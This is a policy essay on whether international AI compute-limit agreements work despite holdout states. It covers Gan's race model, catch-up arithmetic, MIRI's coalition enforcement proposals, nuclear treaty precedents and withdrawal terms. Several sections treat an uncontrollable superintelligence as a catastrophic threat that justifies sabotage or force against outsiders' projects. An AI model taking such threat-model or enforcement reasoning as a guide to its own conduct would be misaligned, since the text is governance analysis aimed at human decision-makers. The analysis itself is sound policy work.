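Military force could matter if an armed group captured a city with a working data centre. The data centre would be a fixed target, and cutting its electricity might be enough to shut it down. Elsewhere, enforcement falls to local police, who can arrest people and seize their equipment if they know where to look.

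## Deciding whether an agreement with holdouts is worth having

Inspections, sanctions and air strikes all leave some chance that a refusing state gets what it wants. Critics of compute limits conclude that the limits bind only those who obey them, and so give an advantage to those who don't. Any law binds only those who obey it, but the advantage to holdouts is the serious objection, because governments would be right to reject an agreement that left its members worse off than no agreement.

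### Three versions of the objection

An agreement could increase the danger if the holdouts are less careful than the countries that join. The cautious countries stop, and a reckless one gets to the dangerous technology first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this using illustrative inputs, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader's project has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a government cap on monthly risk lowers that to 65%. But if the follower is racing too, the same cap raises the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. This happens because the cap slows the leader late in development, when its models are most dangerous, which lets the follower draw close at that stage. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

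Other kinds of restraint do better in the same model. If the leader spends 5% of its computing on more capable models and 25% on safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%. So a domestic slowdown doesn't necessarily backfire.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, which they consider worse than holding out. They think American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. China is also behind in several important areas, they argue, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear arms control as precedents. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny its adversaries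 the technology without asking for their cooperation.

History gives them some support. The Soviet Union kept a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, as Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. But that convention had no inspectors. Versailles failed because other governments knew that Germany was cheating and lacked the will to act, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. Neither case shows that an agreement with inspectors and penalties set in advance must fail. The United States can also leave an agreement if it believes another country is cheating. It left a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it.

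Their alternative also depends on controlling people who haven't agreed to anything. Smugglers may already have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, and a country outside any agreement has no reason to help stop them.

A third version holds that it is too late. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues that knowledge "cannot be uninvented" once it has spread (*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Australian Institute of International Affairs). He cites the advanced phone processor that the Chinese company SMIC made for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. He thinks a pause would collapse as soon as one side suspected the other of breaking it. He prefers restraints that benefit whoever adopts them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and setting up crisis hotlines.

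This is right about models and methods that are already public. It applies less to models that nobody has trained, and knowing how to make a chip doesn't mean being able to make millions, as Huawei's small output shows. Amir's proposals may also need more trust than he suggests. He notes that AI shortens military decisions from hours to minutes, so an army that removed the human from the process might shoot first.

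### Holdouts learn from the leaders

Followers copy leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' outputs. If the leaders stop, followers soon have less to copy. The objection tends to overlook this, assuming that a holdout would progress at the same speed whatever everyone else did.

In a simplified version of Gan's model, the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap each month through its own research, *a*, and a fixed share of the remaining gap through copying, *δ*. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, then:

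Months to catch up = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

The follower gains less from copying as the gap closes, so the last stretch is slow. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead in months, though how much longer is uncertain. Gan uses a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch up. That requires copying to supply around 80% of the follower's initial progress, and nobody has measured the real share. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

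If copying matters that much, security at the leading laboratories could delay a follower as much as an embargo would. In the model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.3.

The value of those months depends on what people do with them. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to be ready. In Gan's model, being ready has to include protection from a holdout's project, because safety research that protects only the country doing it helps little. If the leader pauses alone for a year to work on safety, and the first country to finish can then protect the world from the other's project, the pause reduces the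 chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%.

### What a coalition cannot prevent

The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers the objection more directly, arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can hold back outsiders without universal membership. Most potential troublemakers would never have enough chips to matter.

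An agreement would still need broad membership. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The other 18% is roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 360 clusters of 10,000 each. Much of it is presumably in countries friendly to the United States or China, but those countries would have to join too.

The team acknowledges the damage outsiders could do and concedes that a pause without global coverage can't fully remove the danger.

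| What an outsider could do | The team's main answer |
|---|---|
| Build superintelligence | Deny it chips, then use sanctions, sabotage and, in the end, force |
| Make members pay to monitor it, which puts small countries off joining | Rich founding members bear most of the cost |
| Host secret research for a member | Ban members from assisting such research anywhere, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers |
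| Attract AI researchers | Offer them safer work, discourage travel and threaten arrest |
| Rush to finish, so that members give up on the agreement and race too | Detect the project early and disrupt it |
| Produce a model more capable than any in the member states | Target the model as well as the hardware |
| Improve chips and algorithms until small clusters are enough | Lower the agreement's thresholds |
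| Undercut members' companies, which then lobby against the agreement | Ban imports of its AI services |

Some of these answers are better than others. Governments know how to use import bans, which are an ordinary tool of trade policy. Targeting a model is much harder, because copies survive. Researchers may be the biggest weakness. The If Anyone Builds It draft cites an estimate by David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing to develop a leading model. If that is roughly right, a holdout would gain a great deal by recruiting ten of them, and customs services would not detect it.

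The team expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's hardware advantage. That looks optimistic. If the computing needed fell tenfold each year, a hundredfold advantage would last only two years against a holdout copying what the coalition already had. The team may be right about a holdout trying to surpass the coalition's models, which would be harder.

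According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. Most governments would probably choose not to impede, which would leave the cost of enforcement and the risk of retaliation to the United States and China.

### The verdict depends on the danger

People who disagree about holdouts often have different dangers in mind. An agreement that works well against one can be useless against another.

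| | A superintelligence nobody can control | A military advantage over rivals | Misuse of widely available models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors the agreement can tolerate | None that can finish the job | Several weak ones, but no major power | Many users, but no leading developer that publishes its models |
| What delay is worth | A great deal, if researchers use it to learn how to control such systems | Little, unless it preserves a lead or a balance | A great deal where defenders can act within months, otherwise little |
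| Is compute the right thing to limit? | Yes, for as long as building one takes a large cluster | Partly, since some useful military models are tiny | Only for models that nobody has released yet |

If a single uncontrollable superintelligence could kill everyone, the agreement has to stop every project, which ordinary deterrence isn't designed to do. In Gan's main example, two countries pause together and each decides whether to cheat. Both obey if monitors have about a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time, because a country caught cheating does no better than it would in an open race. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the countries would need nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what either would be willing to pay for.

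The usual penalty for cheating is also weak here. In the model, a country that catches another cheating restarts its own development. But if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the honest country does better by letting the cheat go ahead, and the cheat knows it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. This helps explain why the MIRI draft relies on sabotage and force to stop a project, since joining the race would increase the danger.

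Fogelson and colleagues point out that the danger from many competing AI systems depends on whether the worst system or the average one determines the outcome. If one badly behaved system is enough for disaster, every defector is alarming. If well-behaved systems can defend against a few bad ones, having many capable systems may even reduce the danger, and an agreement could still work despite some cheating. Nobody has settled this question, and it matters more to whether an agreement is worth having than any detail of the inspection rules.

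**Military advantage** depends only on relative strength. If the United States and China both stopped at the same point, neither would lose ground to the other, and a much weaker state that refused to stop would remain much weaker for some time. The agreement could survive North Korea's refusal, but not cheating by China or the United States. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore strongest in this case.

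It is reasonable for great powers to limit computing because having more of it remains useful against a rival. In Fogelson and colleagues' chess example, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so extra computing is worthless against a human, but it can still decide a game against another chess program. Rival armed forces are in the same position as two chess programs. A delay that applied equally to both would give neither an advantage, though it might give them time to set up Amir's hotlines.

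To misuse AI, a fraudster or terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the task. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can only delay a restricted developer from reaching abilities of this kind. An agreement can still be worth having if many individual offenders evade it, as long as each does limited harm and none can cause a pandemic. But one capable developer outside the agreement can defeat it by publishing its models, because any offender in the world can then use them.

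Delay is most useful against hackers, because defenders can use the time to repair software. For models already online, controls on users and dangerous materials do more than any limit on chips. The argument that knowledge can't be recalled applies fully to those models, but an agreement could still prevent the next ones.

### A good nuclear result would not be good enough

Whether the nuclear record counts as a success depends on the standard used. In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, which would have made twelve in all, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Today there are nine nuclear powers. More than thirty states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and South Africa built half a dozen and then dismantled them. Knox and Squassoni write that most observers give the NPT the main credit for stopping the spread.

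Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They are about 2% of the world's states, so by any normal standard the treaty has done well. The world has lived with their arsenals because a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and fear of retaliation gives it a reason not to. But if MIRI is right, building a superintelligence could itself be the disaster. The If Anyone Builds It draft compares a single superintelligence built by any country outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would fail, because a superintelligence built by just one of the four holdouts would be catastrophic.

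Suppose ten states could build such a system and an agreement limited each one's chance of doing so to 10%. If those chances were independent, there would be only a 35% chance that none of them built one. To raise that to 90%, the agreement would have to limit each state's chance to about 1%.

For the other two dangers, a result like the NPT's would be excellent. The world would be safer with nine countries holding advanced military AI than with thirty, and each developer that agreed not to publish dangerous models would leave criminals with fewer to choose from.

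### Leaving when a holdout gets ahead

Governments will be more willing to accept a limit if they know what happens when an outsider overtakes them. Finke looked at how comparable agreements end and found that none specifies what would show that the limits had achieved their purpose. The agreements deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out when the limit on training could safely rise, taking account of loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would have to accept its conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

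Finke would also let a party withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, mainly because an outsider might catch up. He would leave this right out if no outsider could develop frontier AI. Without it, a party would normally need everyone's consent to leave. The Vienna Convention does excuse a party after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress would probably qualify. But that defence looks weak, because it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties that wrote rules about holdouts have plainly foreseen this one.

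The notice period matters because a party has to discover the holdout's project, give notice and restart its own work before the holdout catches up. Gan's catch-up times give a rough estimate of how long the party has if the holdout is six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a project that starts later catches up faster.

| Rival's project starts | Time until it catches up | Time to discover it, with 4 months' notice | Time to discover it, with 12 months' notice |
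|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 8 months | None |
| After 1 year | 8.6 months | 4.6 months | None |
| After 2 years | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | None |

Finke's four months would be workable at first but would leave little margin after two years. The twelve months in the MIRI draft would be too long from the start. The draft also requires a departing state to give up its large clusters, so a state that followed the rules would leave without the means to race. This is consistent with MIRI's view that a second racer would only add to the danger, but a government worried about military inferiority would find these terms unacceptable.

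If a party learns that a holdout is ahead, its best response depends on what it fears. If it fears an uncontrollable superintelligence, it should try to stop or slow the holdout's project rather than leave the agreement to compete. If it fears military defeat, it has good reason to resume development. If it fears misuse, joining a general race would not help much, but it might need better models for defence. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would let its council approve, by a two-thirds vote, exceptions for activities that the agency's director-general considers safe. The drafters could add cyber defence to their examples of such activities.

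A holdout can break up an agreement without being ahead of its members. In December 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences. President George W. Bush said that the treaty stopped the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", a problem Russia had not caused.

The parties could avoid this by raising the limit together, so that they stayed ahead of the holdout and kept inspecting one another. The United States, Britain and France tried something similar after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1936 they signed a new treaty that let them build larger ships if an outsider did. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose what it was building, they raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Japan was building the *Yamato*, which came to more than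 60,000 tons. Members of an AI agreement could just as easily underestimate a holdout's model, and they would have less time to correct the mistake.
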